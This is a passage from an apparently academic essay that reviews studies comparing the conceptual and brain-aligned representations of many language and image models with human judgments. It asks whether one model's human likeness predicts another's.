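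This comparison uses Wikidata, a catalogue in which Hefei is to Anhui as Guiyang is to Guizhou, rather than people's judgments of similarity. Christiansen and colleagues reasonably argue that such databases record collective human knowledge. But a model could match Wikidata well and still put *winter* on the wrong side of a scale from kind to cruel, because Wikidata doesn't record how winter feels.

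### Sixty-seven models, one of them compared with people

A direct test of carry-over would compare many models with one another and with people, all on the same items. *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came close to this, using 67 open models without instruction tuning and the 1,854 THINGS objects. This is a different group from Xu, Peng and colleagues, who studied ratings of the senses and movement.

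Each model received a few examples of a description followed by an arrow and the word it describes, then a new description and an arrow. For the moon, the description might be "a round, glowing object that hangs up in the sky at night". The model's representation of the concept was its hidden state at the final arrow in the second-to-last layer. This method avoids two problems with token embeddings. A description is rarely ambiguous in the way that *bat* is, and the number of tokens in the word doesn't matter.

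With 24 examples, Llama 3 70B named the right object 89% of the time. The better another model was at this task, the more closely its similarity matrix matched Llama 3 70B's, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across models. Models that were right more than 70% of the time formed a tight group, while those below 50% differed from the group and from one another.

Some of this link is almost automatic. The hidden state just before the answer has to encode the word the model is about to write, so two models that both write *moon* encode the same word there, while a model that writes *lamp* encodes a different one. Part of the finding is therefore that models which give the same right answers have similar states when they answer. The agreement may be weaker in earlier layers.

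Xu, Zhang and colleagues report likeness to people only for Llama 3 70B, which newer models have long since overtaken. Its similarities between words had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings in SimLex-999, a test designed to separate real similarity (*cup* and *mug*) from mere association (*cup* and *coffee*), compared with 0.58 for averaged BERT vectors. The model also placed objects within a category on scales, such as animals by speed. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, its placements had a median correlation of 0.82 with people's.

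The model did less well on the odd-one-out choices. The final version of the paper gives an accuracy of 52.4%, down from 63.2% in an earlier version. Guessing would get 33.3%, and people's inconsistency limits any model to about 67.7%, so the model achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on guessing. It failed most often where people had judged by colour, followed by texture and shape.

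The study therefore shows that capable models converge on Llama 3 70B and that Llama 3 70B resembles people fairly well. It doesn't report whether the models closest to Llama are also closest to people, so it leaves open whether likeness to humans carries over from one model to another. Its closest evidence comes from varying the number of examples in Llama's own prompt. With more examples, Llama's similarity matrix varied less from one set of examples to another and predicted people's judgments better. But more examples also specify the task more clearly, which could explain both improvements.

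The missing test needs no new data, because the group already has hidden states from 67 models for the same objects, and the human choices about those objects are public. Comparing each model's matrix with the human matrix would give all three correlations for every pair of models, and therefore the actual values of *p*.

### Where models agree with one another

Likeness to people and agreement among models are connected in one direction by arithmetic. If *N* models have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, their average correlation with people can't exceed

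$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,\bar r}{N}}$$

For a large number of models this limit is about $\sqrt{\bar r}$. Models that agree at only 0.25 on average can't match people at more than about 0.5 on average, because they can't all be close to the same target while they are far from one another. But models can agree perfectly and all match people poorly, so only experiments can show whether agreement among models predicts a match with people.

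Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, used brain recordings to test whether models resemble people more on items that the models represent alike. They separated the sentences that a set of language models represented most alike from those that the models represented most differently, and did the same with images and image models. The models matched people's brain responses better on the high-agreement items. The researchers conclude that networks resemble brains because successful networks and brains converge on the same representations.

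The cap on average likeness probably didn't force this result, because brain recordings are noisy and scores are usually well below the cap. The result is therefore evidence for carry-over, and it suggests that an unmeasured model is most likely to resemble people on the items where the measured models agree. But another possible explanation is that some sentences are odd or hard to interpret, so models have seen little like them and people's brain responses to them vary. Models would then agree less with one another and with people on those sentences, even if no shared representation produced the high scores on the others.

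Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found a similar result for parts of image networks instead of items. Networks with different designs and tasks shared a set of dimensions for natural images, and the dimensions common to most networks also best matched people's brain responses. This is encouraging for the carry-over of features common to many models, but it provides little evidence about features that only A and B share.

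Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, object to the way Hosseini and colleagues label items. Whether an item counts as one of high agreement depends on the rest of the collection, so the same sentence could get the opposite label in another set. They propose a score that doesn't have this problem. It rotates all models' vectors towards a common average, using one set of items to find the rotations, and then takes a new item *j* and averages the cosines between its rotated vectors $y_{pj}$ in all pairs of the *N* models:

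$$S_j=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\cos\big(y_{pj},\,y_{qj}\big)$$

Twelve language models from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families could share one space in this way. For 300 new texts, the nearest vector from another model represented the same text between 55% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. Texts on which one group of models agreed tended to be texts on which other groups agreed too, although this tendency was weaker than for images. The tendency was only slight between trained and untrained models, so the wording of the texts isn't its main cause.

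The evidence linking this score to people is mixed. Images with high agreement tended to be typical of their category, as measured in the networks' own feature spaces, but agreement didn't vary significantly with how memorable, nameable or recognisable people found the images. This doesn't contradict the brain results, because people can name a picture easily without placing it among other pictures as the networks do. Saha and colleagues mapped the representations of separately trained image and language models into one space, where the similarities between pictures and texts closely followed people's judgments of how well the two matched.

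### Do the same factors bring models closer to brains?

If models converge on a representation that people share, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by reviewing 25 fMRI studies published since 2023. It examined whether the match with brain activity increases with model size and breadth of training, two of the factors that Huh and colleagues had proposed.

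Whether larger models predict brain activity better depends on the controls. Antonello and colleagues found that predictions improved with the logarithm of a model's size, and two other groups also found a better match for larger models. But when Lin and colleagues accounted for the predictions of untrained models with the same design and number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In another study, Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words already brings a model close to the best match with brain activity, although training on much more text continues to improve its predictions of the next word.

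Aw and colleagues compared 25 models and found that instruction tuning, which broadens a model's training, improved the match with the brain by 6% on average. Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of equal size. Meek and colleagues fine-tuned models on moral reasoning, or directly on brain recordings of people making moral judgments, and neither method consistently improved the match.

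López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains. That conclusion seems too strong for model size, where the evidence from the study with the strictest control goes against it. Nearly all of the evidence (22 of the 25 studies) also comes from fitted linear maps. These favor wide models, which give the map more features to fit, and they are the one kind of measure for which similarity between models A and B guarantees nothing about B's similarity to people. The studies also report average trends, so they don't show whether two particular models that resemble each other match the brain equally well.

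### The earlier cases side by side

The experiments in the previous sections mostly measured one of the two links that carry-over needs.

| Case | Compared with | Items | Models | Measure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One another | 20,000 random tokens | Sizes within a family, some pruned from others | RSA | High in GPT-2 and in Llama 3's unembeddings, low in Gemma 2 |
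| Dar | One another | Wikipedia passages | Five text encoders | Texts matched after a rotation | 96–100% |
| Koepke and colleagues | One another | Long captions within a class | Six, from several families | RSA | 0.94–0.98 |
| Usama and Chang | One another | 800 test questions | 14, from eight families | CKA | Average 0.61 |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | People | 301 words, 28 scales | Three families | Correlation with ratings | 0.3–0.7 in Gemma 3, moderately weaker in the others |
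| Studdiford and colleagues | People | 128 objects | About 75 | Fit after the best rotation, from answers | 0.025–0.49 |
| Xu, Peng and colleagues | People | 4,442 words, senses and movement | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Correlation with ratings, from answers | Medians of 0.35 and 0.57 |
| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | One another, and one model with people | 1,854 described objects | 67 | RSA | Closer among capable models |

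The highest agreement between models comes from long texts, while the comparisons with people mostly use single words. The models also aren't fully independent, because their training text overlaps. This weakens the case that separate learners discover the same concepts. In practice, it matters less for whether one model's likeness to humans carries over to the next, because the next model will probably be trained on the public web too.

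The comparisons with people allow a different argument, which doesn't need $r_{AB}$. If the measured models are a fair sample of their kind, and B is of the same kind, B's likeness to people will probably fall within their range. This argument is weaker when their scores vary widely. In the triplet task, instruction-tuned models scored from below 0.1 to 0.49, so "instruction-tuned" is too broad a kind. If benchmarks of reasoning and instruction-following account for about 70% of the variation, as estimated earlier, knowing a new model's results on them would cut the typical prediction error by about 45% compared with guessing the average.

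The number of families also limits what a sample can show. Kozlowski and colleagues' scales have results for 13 sets of vectors, but these come from only three families. If results within a family correlate at *ρ*, a sample of *n* models in families of size *m* is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With *ρ* = 0.8, the 13 sets are worth between three and four. They support the expectation that a new Llama or Gemma of similar size will put words on these scales much as its relatives do, and they support it much less for a model from a developer nobody has tested. Even within a family there are exceptions, such as the smallest tuned Gemma 3 in the triplet task.

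How researchers chose the first model also matters. If they test ten models and publish the result for the one that looks most human, part of its high score is luck or an unusual strength, and the next model will tend to score lower. A result is more likely to carry over if they picked the model for some other reason, such as its size or licence.

### When anybody needs the inference

Researchers can usually measure an open model's likeness to humans directly, so inferring it from another model makes sense only as a first guess. Anyone can download the weights, look up the token embeddings of a few hundred words, compute their scores on a kind–cruel scale and correlate them with published ratings. This takes minutes for a small model. Using hidden states takes somewhat longer and requires choosing a layer and a prompt, but it is still much less work than collecting ratings from people.

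Outsiders can't read the hidden states of the strongest closed models of 2026, because the developers give access to answers but not to weights. Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied only open models for this reason. The developers can run these comparisons themselves and could publish the results, so inferring a closed model's likeness to humans from that of other models is only a substitute for measuring it.

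Some companies also sell access to a text encoder, which is a separate network from the chat model. Christiansen and colleagues used one such encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, to represent GPT-3 in their comparison. The encoder's match with Wikidata is therefore only indirect evidence about GPT-3.

Outsiders can directly compare a closed model's answers with people's by asking it to rate the same words or judge the same triplets, but they have to infer how well its internal vectors match people's judgments. Suppose its answers correlate with those judgments at 0.9, and its vectors correlate with its own answers at 0.55, as Llama 3.1 8B's did. The vectors' correlation with people's judgments could then be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. The lower limit is above zero, but it depends on the 0.55, which comes from a much smaller model and a single choice of layer.

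Findings from open models may also not carry over to a closed model that falls outside the range studied. The open models in these studies have at most about 70 billion parameters, and many had little or no training after the initial text prediction. Later training can change the result, as reinforcement learning did for OLMo 2 7B in the triplet task, and a closed model may have had far more of it.

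Researchers can check how far to trust the inference by treating an open model as if it were closed. They would predict its likeness to people using measurements of other model families and only what outsiders would know about the model itself, such as its answers and benchmark scores. They would then compare the prediction with the likeness measured from the model's internal representations. Repeating this for each family would give a typical error for predictions about a family that nobody has measured. Researchers would have to compute the error separately for each attribute, because a method that predicts the good–bad scale well could still fail on taste or movement.
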